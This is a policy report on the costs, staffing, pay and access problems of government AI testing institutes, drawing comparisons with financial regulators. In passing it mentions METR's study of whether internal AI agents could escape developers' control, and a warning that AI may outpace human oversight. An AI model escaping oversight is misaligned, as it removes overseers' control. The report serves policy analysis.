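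In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend. Combined with the token estimate, the 4.7-month doubling time means that a test at the limit of models' abilities needs about 3.5 to 6 times as many tokens each year.

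A billion tokens cost $850 at the price of AISI's range runs. If an institute gave each model five attempts at each of 96 week-long tasks, and each attempt used a billion tokens, it would pay $408,000 per model, or $4.9 million for a dozen. AISI could afford this with about 6% of its core budget, but CAISI would have to spend half of its allocation. Falling prices per token would reduce these sums, but newer and larger models may cost more per token, so the net effect is hard to predict.

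An institute could save money by keeping its token caps low, but its results would be less reliable. AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with caps of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, 10 to 1,000 times the usual caps. Newer models usually gained more from a high cap, so a low cap hides more of a model's ability with each generation.

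Their main experiment covered 398 tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model ran ten times on each task, for a total of 23,880 runs. If every run had reached its cap, the experiment would have used about 329 billion tokens and cost roughly $280,000 at the same price. The actual cost was probably much lower, since many runs finish early. On the medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual cap, so an institute does not need a large token allowance for every test.

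Showing that a model rarely succeeds at a task takes many runs, which adds to the cost. If a model fails a test 10 times out of 10, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. An institute would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it was below 0.1%. On a range at $85 a run, 300 runs would cost $25,500 and 3,000 would cost $255,000 for a single model.

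The institutes also have to test more models. McFadyen and colleagues list 12 models that OpenAI and Anthropic released between April 2025 and April 2026, or about one a month between them. A team that needs two weeks to test each one can keep up, but has little time left to build new tests or examine other developers' models.

Evaluators need new tests because newer models can solve the old ones. The Last Ones went from unsolved to routine in months. By July 2026, four publicly available closed models had completed it, and the most capable did so in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. METR has the same problem: its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few to set an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the central estimate from about 14 hours to 8 or 20.

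Of these costs, inference has the best-measured trend. There is no comparable published series for the costs of staff time, building tests or recruiting participants. This gap is serious because people probably account for most of the cost of an evaluation today. Baselines will need more hours of human work as tasks get longer, though it is unclear how hourly pay will change.

An institute can't answer some questions without the developer's help, however much it spends on inference. To measure how dangerous American models could be, CAISI used versions with some safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide. An institute also needs the developer's records to find out whether a model saw the test questions during training. Private tests such as PortBench avoid that problem, but they don't show what else was in the training data or how the company uses the model internally.

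### METR as a comparison

METR, a private team, has a budget close to CAISI's. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* puts its 2025 operating budget at around $8.2 million. GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* lists annual revenue of $14 million without giving the year. Both figures may be right, because a charity can receive donations well before it spends them. METR listed 25 technical staff besides its leadership in November 2026. AISI, which has several times METR's money, had about 90 technical staff in August 2025.

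METR has been very influential for its size. It found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years, and forecasters now rely heavily on that result. METR's *Why donate?* also describes a study of whether AI agents used inside frontier developers could escape the developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, which gave METR information about their internal use of AI that ordinary customers do not have.

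METR is partly independent of developers. It takes no money from AI companies or donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses "significant free tokens" from developers. It also depends partly on governments, since AISI is among its donors and the AI Office pays it for advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Public institutes can therefore buy some of the expertise they lack, although several of them may then rely on the same few people.

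METR's capacity is limited too. By May 2026 it had published no time horizons for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, and it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a time horizon for an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, a month after the model's announcement, whereas AISI published its cyber results within six days of the announcement. The two were measuring different things, but AISI's larger team and early access probably helped it publish sooner.

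Other non-profits can also raise substantial sums. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026, more than twice CAISI's annual allocation, and a separate $600,000 for computing in July. The computing grant alone would pay for about 7,000 runs on AISI's ranges. Non-profits can therefore afford to test frontier models too, but they have no legal power to demand access and must persuade donors to keep funding them.

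## What the record of hiring, departures and lost access shows

Low pay explains only part of the institutes' trouble between 2024 and 2026. AISI built a team of more than 100 technical staff on public salaries, helped by special permission to hire quickly. The AI Office can pay some specialists about as much after tax as AISI does, but takes months to hire them. CAISI lost two directors in four months, and the first was fired within days. In September 2026, AISI, the best funded of the three, lost early access to new American models because the White House asked developers to withhold them.

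Three bodies under three legal systems are too few to isolate the effect of pay. But the order of events can rule out some explanations, and a few figures on contracts and headcounts help test others.

### How AISI hired its specialists

British ministries normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes much longer than hiring by AISI's rivals for staff. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) notes that the people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying.

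The Commission regulates civil-service recruitment, and the law lets it exempt some appointments from open competition. AISI approached it in 2024, and together they tried out "class approvals", which let AISI hire a small number of people for a defined type of job without asking the Commission about each one. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission was satisfied with the results, raised the number of exemptions and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

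Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, credited this process with letting the institute "compete successfully for highly technical, globally sought-after talent". Both the regulator and AISI have an interest in calling the scheme a success, and the Commission gives no figure for how long AISI now takes to hire. But AISI's growth from about 90 technical staff in August 2025 to more than 100 by June 2026 supports their claim. Its early recruits included Leung, who came from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also count recruiting top technical people despite its lower salaries among AISI's main achievements.

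AISI relies on these exemptions far more than most of government does. According to the Civil Service Commission, 4,498 of the 60,544 civil service appointments in 2024–25, or about 7%, bypassed open competition. AISI stands out even more among highly paid posts. The Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people whose appointments departments reported between April and October 2025. AISI hired 15 of them, and the other 18 were all secondees, such as law-firm staff on loan to the competition authority for a few months.

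Pay Band 2 is the second tier of the senior civil service and starts at about £100,000. The list includes people at that salary as well as that grade, so it contains AISI software engineers alongside the heads of testing and alignment. AISI's lower-paid recruits do not appear. For most of those recruits' grades, the Civil Service Commission (2024) lets departments approve exemptions themselves for up to two years.

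### The cost of two-year contracts

All 15 of the AISI appointments were temporary and lasted 24 months. DSIT's *Response* to an earlier question about exemptions likewise described "short-term appointments" of technical staff whose skills the civil service lacked. These appointments let AISI hire faster, but when a term ends, it has to get an extension, appoint the person through open competition or let them go.

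Most of the 15 terms should end during 2027. The heads of testing and alignment both appear in the list for April 2025, so AISI may have to renew or replace both within weeks of each other. If many of the 15 leave, it won't necessarily be because developers outbid AISI, since some may never have planned to stay longer.

Short stays are expensive for a small institute. The number of recruits it needs each year to stay the same size is:

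recruits per year = staff / average stay in years

With 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, AISI would have to hire 50 people a year to avoid shrinking. With an average stay of four years, it would need 25. If each recruit took three months to become fully useful, 12 or 13 people would still be learning the job at any time under the two-year average. A salary increase that persuaded people to stay longer could therefore add testing capacity even if AISI's headcount stayed the same.

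Short stays have some advantages. AISI needs people who know how developers currently train their models, and that knowledge goes out of date. A researcher who would never accept a permanent government job may agree to two years. The exemptions also make it easier to hire someone for a new problem without creating a permanent post. Fast turnover does the most damage in jobs that depend on long experience with AISI's own tests, such as maintaining a cyber range or comparing this year's results with those of three years ago.

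The figures for successful recruitment also omit people who looked at AISI's salary bands and decided not to apply, because nobody records them. If the ten best candidates in the world for a post ignore the advertisement and the eleventh takes the job, AISI's vacancy rate and staff numbers will be the same as if the best candidate had taken it. Better evidence would come from the offers that candidates declined, with their reasons, and from asking researchers at developers whether they had considered a government job.

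### Departures from AISI

There appears to be no published turnover rate for the AI Security Institute (AISI), or any record of how many of its staff have left for developers. Headcounts give a rough indication. AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, and *Director AISI*, its job advertisement from June 2026, gives a total of about 200.

If both counts cover the same groups, AISI's other staff fell from about 160 to 100 or fewer in ten months, while its technical staff grew by at least ten. Developers compete hardest for technical staff, so one would expect the opposite if high pay elsewhere were drawing large numbers of people away. But the two counts may treat secondees or contractors differently. Technical staff could also have grown despite many departures, since a net gain of ten could result from ten hires and no departures or from 50 hires and 40 departures.

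Information is better about AISI's leaders, several of whom changed in 2026. In June the institute was looking for a director and for a scientist to lead it jointly with the director, a post described in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*. The two would have equal standing, with the director in charge of policy, national security and operations. AISI offered a director between £100,000 and £162,500, so one who started at the bottom of the range would earn less than many of the institute's engineers. It asked for a non-binding commitment of at least three years.

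Henry de Zoete was AISI's director by late September, and by November he shared the title with Nate Burnikell. The post was vacant for a few months at most, which suggests that the salary did not prevent AISI from finding a leader, though it may have limited the choice.

Leung left her full-time posts at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. AISI lost the full-time work of someone who had helped to create it, but she did not leave for a developer and can still advise the institute.

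Demand for people like her is likely to grow. On 29 November, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They also wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the parts of the letter that Burnham read to a parliamentary committee the next day.

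The two passages that Burnham quoted are about risk, but they also have implications for AISI's staffing and budget. If models are improving faster than the methods for checking them, an institute of constant size will fall behind even if nobody leaves. Burnham also told the committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and that some of these experts might work inside the companies. Unless the institute could hire more specialists, each one placed in a company would leave one fewer for its own tests.

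Two weeks earlier, another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had made a related point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It named access to talent and the voluntary cooperation of developers as the two things that had made AISI's work possible, and wanted the government to protect both. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to take on more work, including support for British companies that test AI, but warn against overstretching its technical staff. These aims are hard to combine if AISI has to replace half of its specialists every two or three years.

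### Slow recruitment at the AI Office

The AI Office started well. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for it in two rounds in March and July 2024. The office's safety unit attracted some well-qualified people. The first was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI.

Two of the most important jobs proved harder to fill. Applications for a lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. That post and the post of head of the safety unit were both still vacant in autumn 2025, when Transformer described the office's hiring problems. The office therefore spent most of a year without a lead scientific adviser while it was preparing to enforce the law. It is unclear whether the Commission has filled either post since.

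The office as a whole may also have grown more slowly than the Commission intended. In autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, and the Commission planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. In 2026 the Commission still gave the number of staff as "more than 125", and the highest published total was 140. The office may have hired fewer than 35 people, or hired all 35 and lost others. Or the Commission may not have updated its figure, and the office could have grown as planned. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people. The two units that enforce the AI Act had 71 in 2026.

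Pay is part of the explanation, but it does not explain the difference between the AI Office and AISI well. AISI pays some recruits more than the AI Office does, but both pay far less than developers. If developers' salaries were the only cause of the shortage, it should have affected both institutes.

Slow hiring explains more of it. The Commission's recruitment takes several months, and Risto Uuk, who follows EU policy for the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The delay may also leave the Commission with weaker candidates, because people with several offers are the most likely to drop out. Uuk's organisation campaigns for strong regulation of AI and gives money to Transformer's publisher, so he is not a neutral source, but the length of the procedures is not in dispute.

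Nationality rules make the problem worse. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the Commission also prefers to have staff from all 27 member states. András Baneth, the consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this balance and attributed it to an unstated political wish. This preference can still delay an appointment or rule out a good candidate whose country already has many people in the office. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that very few Europeans had the right skills, and that many of them preferred the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

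Grosse-Holz moved from AISI to the AI Office in Brussels, and at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. These moves are too few to show which employer specialists prefer, but they do show that the institutes compete for staff with one another as well as with developers. A pay rise at one institute may therefore draw some of its recruits from another.

Uuk's suggestion that the AI Office was simply less ambitious than AISI gives too little weight to their different jobs. AISI started with £100 million, a narrow technical purpose and the freedom to behave like what its chair, Ian Hogarth, called "great startups within government". The AI Office has more than 100 tasks under the AI Act and is part of a large administration whose pay and recruitment rules also cover thousands of other staff. Its managers could not have copied AISI's methods without the Commission's agreement.

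### CAISI's changes of leadership

Politics had a more direct effect in Washington. CAISI, a Commerce Department unit, got a new director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CAISI had no permanent successor ready when his departure was confirmed on 20 July. It still had none in November, when the head of NIST was also running CAISI.

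Pay cannot explain the April dismissal, since the director did not choose to leave. It also probably doesn't explain Fall's resignation, because he had accepted the salary only three months before. Policy disagreements, working conditions and personal reasons all remain possible. The government chose and lost two directors before either could have had much effect. Federal agencies often take about three months to hire someone, so a specialist Fall decided to recruit in his first week might not have started until he was leaving.

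ABC News reported that CAISI had lost other staff too, but did not say how many or why. Developers' salaries may well have contributed. A change of director every few months may have contributed too, because it makes it hard for staff to know whether their work will continue. Without numbers or reasons, the departures are weak evidence for either explanation.

The timing makes a lack of money or expertise a poor explanation for the end of CAISI's public reports. The center published its joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July, three days after news of Fall's resignation. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing. CAISI's budget did not change in those weeks, and its team clearly had the skills to continue, since it had just assessed a new model within seven days of its release.

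Several other explanations are possible. A new acting head may have wanted to review reports before they appeared. Officials may have decided that results on hacking and biology were too sensitive to publish, although AISI publishes similar results and CAISI did so until July. Or political staff may have wanted to avoid embarrassing American companies or the president. No public evidence shows which explanation is right. If CAISI is still testing models but keeping the results inside the government, it may have lost little of its technical capacity, but outsiders can no longer judge its work.

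The evidence of White House influence is weaker than the evidence on publication. ABC News based its account of CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office on two former officials, who remained anonymous to protect people still working there. Such sources may know a great deal, but they may also have grievances or see only part of what is happening. The separate report that the commerce secretary had invited White House officials to help manage CAISI makes the general picture more credible, but neither report shows that anyone has changed a finding.

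Even if Congress granted CAISI all of the $28.0 million that NIST has requested, the center would still need a director who stays long enough to spend it well. Its role is also becoming more important. President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review, and in September he asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. His administration has not said how it will check whether they comply, though CAISI would be an obvious body to do so.

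### How AISI lost early access in September 2026

AISI's most serious setback of the year was an interruption in access, unrelated to its staff. For one company, the interruption lasted longer than the 17 days usually cited.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early September | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release |
| By 9 September | Anthropic has withheld its newest model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI |
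| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
| 25 September | A British official confirms it to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its decision |

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before companies shared new models with other countries. The official added this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

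The stated reason is plausible. A model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who has not yet fixed them, and a government may reasonably want to fix its own systems first. But AISI works for a close ally and also looks for such flaws, so excluding it may have delayed repairs in Britain and possibly in the United States. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra earlier that month does not necessarily contradict the official, because American agencies may have finished with that model first.

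The strongest evidence of lost access concerns Anthropic. The company restricted Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations and said it was working with the US government to give others access. De Zoete publicly acknowledged that AISI did not have the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the launch of Opus 5.5 as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. What OpenAI did is less clear because the company declined to comment.

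The 17 days match the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so AISI lacked early access to the company's newest models for at least 32 days. That is a long time because developers release a new model about once a month.

AISI could probably test Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models through an ordinary account after their release, though by then it would have lost the chance to find faults before the public could exploit them. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because only the chosen American organisations could use it. The AI Office's legal powers might not have helped either, because the AI Act covers models that companies put on the European market, and Mythos 5.1 was not for sale there.

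The British government first responded by pointing to AISI's resources. On 9 September, after Burnham had faced questions in Parliament about the missing model, a Cabinet Office spokesperson called the institute the "best-funded, best-resourced" in the world. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes the statement, which also mentioned the test of GPT-6 Astra. The claim about funding was probably true, but even ten times the budget would not have enabled AISI to obtain Mythos 5.1 in those weeks.

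Resources may matter indirectly. Developers share models with AISI partly because its staff find faults that the companies want to fix, and a weak institute would have less to offer. AISI's expertise may also have helped persuade the White House to change its mind, though the reasons for the reversal are not public. This expertise gives AISI some bargaining power with developers, but much less with a foreign government that is concerned about its own security.

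American developers can again share unreleased models with AISI without going against the administration's wishes, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which carried a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report. The reversal did not give AISI a right to those models, however. The White House could repeat its request at any time, and a company could refuse to share a model even without such a request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that AISI had its access back but could no longer take it for granted. The September interruption was also not the first of its kind, since the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national earlier in 2026.

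If the White House again insists on going first, AISI's timetable will depend on how quickly American agencies finish their reviews. CAISI, which has a much smaller budget than AISI and no permanent director, would probably do part of that work. A shortage of staff at the American agencies could therefore delay AISI's tests.

### Rules on moving to a developer

Officials who leave government for a company may take confidential information or use their contacts to lobby former colleagues. They may also have favoured a future employer while still in office. Britain's Business Appointment Rules require ministers and civil servants to seek advice or approval before taking certain jobs, usually for up to two years after leaving. Departments handle most civil servants' applications themselves and can impose conditions or a waiting period.

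The best-documented case involving a frontier developer is that of Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister and later became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Business Appointment Application* (2025) reports that Sunak had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a group meeting in May 2023 but had held no one-to-one meetings with the company. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about Anthropic. The committee therefore did not think the job could reasonably look like a reward. It was more concerned that Anthropic might appear to gain unfair access to the government.

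The committee advised Sunak never to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he was also not to lobby or approach the British government on Anthropic's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Anthropic agreed to the conditions in writing. Sunak said he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had set up.

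The two-year limits ran from July 2024, when Sunak left office, so only about ten months remained when the committee gave its advice 14 months later. They had expired by the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute he had founded. There is no suggestion that he had any part in that decision. The government closed the committee in October 2025 and gave its work to other bodies, including the Civil Service Commission.

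Rules of this kind only partly cover a more recent appointment. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, saw a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what checks the government had made and how it would protect commercially valuable information in a letter to the AI minister, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Restrictions on former officials are little help when someone holds both jobs at once. The usual safeguard is recusal, which means staying out of decisions that affect the other employer, but it becomes less effective as more of an agency's projects involve AI.

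American and European rules also restrict former officials without generally banning them from working for a developer. In the United States, former officials may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they personally worked on. Senior officials also have to wait a year before lobbying their old agency. Former EU staff have to declare any new job they take within two years of leaving. The Commission can forbid the job if it relates to work they did in their last three years of service and conflicts with the Commission's interests.

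When staff leave a testing institute for a developer, the greatest risk is probably the disclosure of its private tests rather than lobbying. An engineer who makes this move from AISI knows which private tests the institute uses and where they are weak. The duty of confidentiality covers this information, but AISI would find it hard to detect a breach. A developer that knew the tests could train its model to do well on them, and AISI might then mistake a higher score for a safer model. AISI could reduce this risk by replacing the private tests whenever someone with detailed knowledge of them leaves, but that would be expensive.

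Stricter rules would also make recruitment harder. An engineer who spent two years at AISI and then had to wait another year before joining a developer would give up three years of a developer's pay instead of two, which would raise the cost of working at AISI by half. Many of AISI's recruits are on two-year contracts, and developers are among their most likely next employers. A long waiting period might therefore deter the people with recent industry experience whom AISI finds hardest to attract.

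## What studies of other regulators show

The AI institutes are too new and too small to show how pay affects a public body's staff. Older regulators have competed with richer industries for staff for decades, and economists have followed the careers of tens of thousands of their employees. These studies give good evidence that higher pay attracts more recruits, and more capable ones, but weaker evidence that it keeps them. It is harder to tell whether higher pay improves oversight, because a regulator's performance is hard to measure.

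### Higher pay at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises American stock markets. In 1989 Congress let several bank regulators set salaries outside the General Schedule, the ordinary federal pay scale, but left the SEC on that scale. By 2002 some bank regulators paid up to 40% more for similar work, according to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, a plan it sent to Congress. More than 1,300 people, over 40% of the SEC's staff, had left in four years. Congress had by then allowed the SEC to match the bank regulators' pay, and the SEC's new pay scale started in May 2002.

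GAO's *Securities And Exchange Commission* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, found that current and former SEC staff saw inadequate pay as the main reason people left. GAO received answers from 1,380 current and 336 former attorneys, accountants and examiners, about 70% of those it asked.

Turnover at the SEC fell sharply around the time of the reform. The agency's plan gives the figures for all permanent employees in 2000 and 2001, and Hillman's testimony to Congress, *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2003), covers the three main professions. The Block's *Government report* (2022) gives the figures for 2020 and 2022.

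| Fiscal year | SEC turnover | Staff counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13.8% | All permanent employees |
| 2001 | 8.5% | All permanent employees |
| 2001 | 9% | Attorneys, accountants and examiners |
| 2002 | 6% | Attorneys, accountants and examiners |
| 2003, by July | About 4% | Attorneys, accountants and examiners |
| 2020 | 3.8% | Whole agency |
| 2022 | 6.4% | Whole agency |

The largest fall in SEC staff turnover came before the new pay scale existed. The temporary special pay rates that the SEC introduced in March 2001 may explain part of it. But the boom in technology shares had also ended, and law firms and banks were hiring fewer people. Hillman warned that the job market might explain some of the later fall too. Turnover across the federal government barely changed between 2000 and 2001, so the cause was probably specific to the SEC or to finance.

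The SEC's chairman, William Donaldson, reported an even steeper fall in turnover, from 8% in 2001 to 1.5% in 2003, in Government Executive's *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult* (2004), though he may have counted different staff. The SEC's turnover rate was about twice the federal rate in 2000 but roughly equal to it two decades later. Going Concern's *The SEC's Attrition Rate is Up* gives a federal average of 6.1% for 2021. The SEC's improvement relative to the federal rate is consistent with a lasting benefit from higher pay, though much else changed in those 20 years. The agency-wide rate also hid a serious problem among senior officers, 20.8% of whom left in 2022.

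Recruitment improved less than retention. The SEC received a 45% budget increase in February 2003, five months into the fiscal year, and planned to add 842 posts. By July it had filled only a few and was unlikely to spend all the money. This was partly because of slow hiring rules, and Congress exempted accountants, economists and examiners from them that month. Even with higher pay and faster hiring, the SEC struggled to find accountants a year later, and its officials cited competition from private firms, according to GAO (2004). CAISI could have the same trouble if Congress grants its larger budget halfway through a year.

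In an earlier pay rise, starting in 1992, the SEC paid experienced attorneys and accountants about 10% above the normal scale. This helped at first, but staff on the special rates did not get the local pay increases that other federal employees received from 1994, so the advantage gradually disappeared. AISI's technical allowance is similarly losing value, because it shrinks whenever basic civil-service pay rises.

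GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004) found that after the 2002 reform, staff were much happier with their pay but less happy with their supervisors and the appraisal system. The auditors surveyed a random sample of 531 people and received 388 usable responses. They excluded anyone hired in the previous three years to keep the results comparable with 2001. The survey therefore covered only people who had stayed, and they were probably more satisfied than those who had left.

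### Performance pay and promotion

The SEC changed how it paid people as well as how much. It replaced nearly automatic annual rises with rises based on performance, as eight other financial regulators did between 1981 and 2006. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2026) compares agencies that made this change with others that had not yet made it, following 31,871 employees from three years before each reform to three years after.

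Voluntary departures rose by 43% to 57% relative to the average, or about 3.4 percentage points a year. The reforms did not significantly change average pay, but they made government pay riskier by widening the spread of salaries by about a quarter and making large pay cuts more common. People who had accepted a large pay cut to join the government were more likely to stay than those who had given up little.

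This result can be true even though the SEC's turnover fell. Chen and colleagues compared people in the same occupation and year, which removes the effect of a weak job market. Their estimate is also an average across all the reforms, with no separate result for the SEC. Its main weakness is that the comparison covers only ten agencies, too few for the usual statistical tests to be very reliable. But a 2004 reform of senior executives' pay supports the finding. The reform raised the pay ceiling and tied pay rises to performance, and departures still increased by about 40%.

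Performance pay also raised one measure of productivity, the number of regulatory documents each person worked on, by 75%. This part of the study covers 724 people at six agencies and counts documents but does not measure their quality. AI institutes would face a similar problem if they paid for results. Rewarding testers for the number of faults they found could lead them to look for easy faults and neglect the slow work of building new tests.

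The SEC's enforcement attorneys provide somewhat better evidence on quality. Kalmenovitz (2019), in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators*, studied all of them from 2002 to 2017 and found that those with better promotion prospects, or more to gain from promotion, brought more cases and were better at detecting severe misconduct. The records covered 3,178 enforcement actions, according to Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, which has the same title. But the study concerns the pay gap between one grade and the next inside the SEC, so it does not show that raising everyone's pay would have improved enforcement.

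### A wage experiment in Mexico

The best evidence on recruitment comes from a 2011 experiment in Mexico, where the government was hiring for a regional development programme. It advertised 5,000 pesos a month at some recruitment sites and 3,750 at others. The organisers chose at random which sites offered the higher wage, so other differences between the sites should have averaged out. They also chose at random which suitable candidates received job offers. The experiment covered 1,920 people from 113 schools in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*.

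Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) found in *Strengthening State Capabilities* that the higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and more suitable personalities. They also tested the common objection that high public salaries attract people who care about money and not about public service. Applicants at the higher-wage sites were at least as interested in public work as the others.

More people also accepted when the offer was higher. Economists express this as the elasticity of labour supply:

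elasticity = percentage change in people willing to take the job / percentage change in pay

Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 10% pay rise would increase the number of willing recruits by about 20%, an elasticity of about 2. Candidates were less likely to accept jobs that were far away or in struggling municipalities, but higher pay partly offset this.

The random design makes this evidence more convincing than the SEC's turnover figures, but the jobs were very different from testing AI models. The higher wage was only a third above the lower one, and few applicants had offers many times higher. The experiment measured who applied and who accepted, but not how long they stayed or how well they worked.

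### Moves from bank regulators to banks

A regulator's best people often leave for the industry they supervise. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators. They used the CVs to reconstruct when each person moved between regulation and the private sector from 1988 to 2013.

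More people left for private jobs when the economy was strong. Staff with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years. Stays also became shorter over time. About 88% of people who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who joined in 2008. Still, bank regulators moved between regulation and the private sector less than half as often as private employees changed jobs.

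The sample is skewed because younger people are more likely to post a CV online and retired people are less likely to. About 60% of the profiles also came from the Federal Reserve, many of whose employees do not supervise banks. The link with the economy is probably more reliable than the exact length of stays. It suggests that the AI institutes will find it hardest to keep staff while developers are growing fast, as they are now, and that a slump in AI would help the institutes even if public pay stayed the same.

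### Leniency or skill

Two main accounts describe how the prospect of an industry job affects officials. In the quid pro quo account, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. In the schooling account, they work hard to acquire and show skills that companies will pay for, so a tough official may have better job prospects than a lenient one. The schooling incentive can also do harm, since officials may favour complicated rules that only insiders understand.

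Lucca and colleagues tested the two accounts with records of severe penalties against banks. When enforcement was strict, slightly more regulators moved to banks, and many more people joined the regulators. If leniency led to jobs, fewer regulators should have moved to banks at those times. This favours the schooling account for regulators as a group, but a few officials could have done favours for particular banks without affecting the totals. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve".

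Research on SEC trial lawyers similarly found that those who pursued cases more aggressively between 1990 and 2007 were more likely to move to private law firms. JD Supra's *Breaking Study Confirms What I Think* notes that the research covers cases in court but not the investigations before them. This gap is important because an official can drop an investigation quietly, while a lawyer's performance at trial is public.

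Research on patent examiners also supports the leniency account. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) reviews earlier research which found that examiners grant more patents to firms that later hire them. An examiner decides individual applications from a particular firm, so a favour is easy to do and hard for others to notice.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao also studied officials before they left. Senior officials are banned from lobbying their old agency for one year only if their basic salary reached a threshold. Using payroll records for 22 million people, the economists found unusually many staff just below that threshold at 35 agencies. About 31% of these staff appeared to be holding their pay down, giving up an average of $11,000. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its staff began to cluster below the threshold only after the exemption ended. This is strong evidence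 that officials plan for an industry job long before they have an offer.

The evidence that regulators become lenient is weaker. The agencies with clusters imposed 51% fewer paperwork rules than other agencies, but they also differed in their powers and in the industries they supervised. Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could explain part of the result. Kalmenovitz also wrote or co-wrote the studies of promotion and performance pay, so much of this research comes from one economist's work on American federal records.

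Companies gain something from hiring former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day they announced such a hire. Investors could have been valuing either expertise or influence, and the rise does not show which.

On the evidence so far, skill seems to matter more where an official's work is public and success is easy to recognise, as in a trial. Leniency is a greater danger where an official has wide discretion and outsiders can't see the decision.

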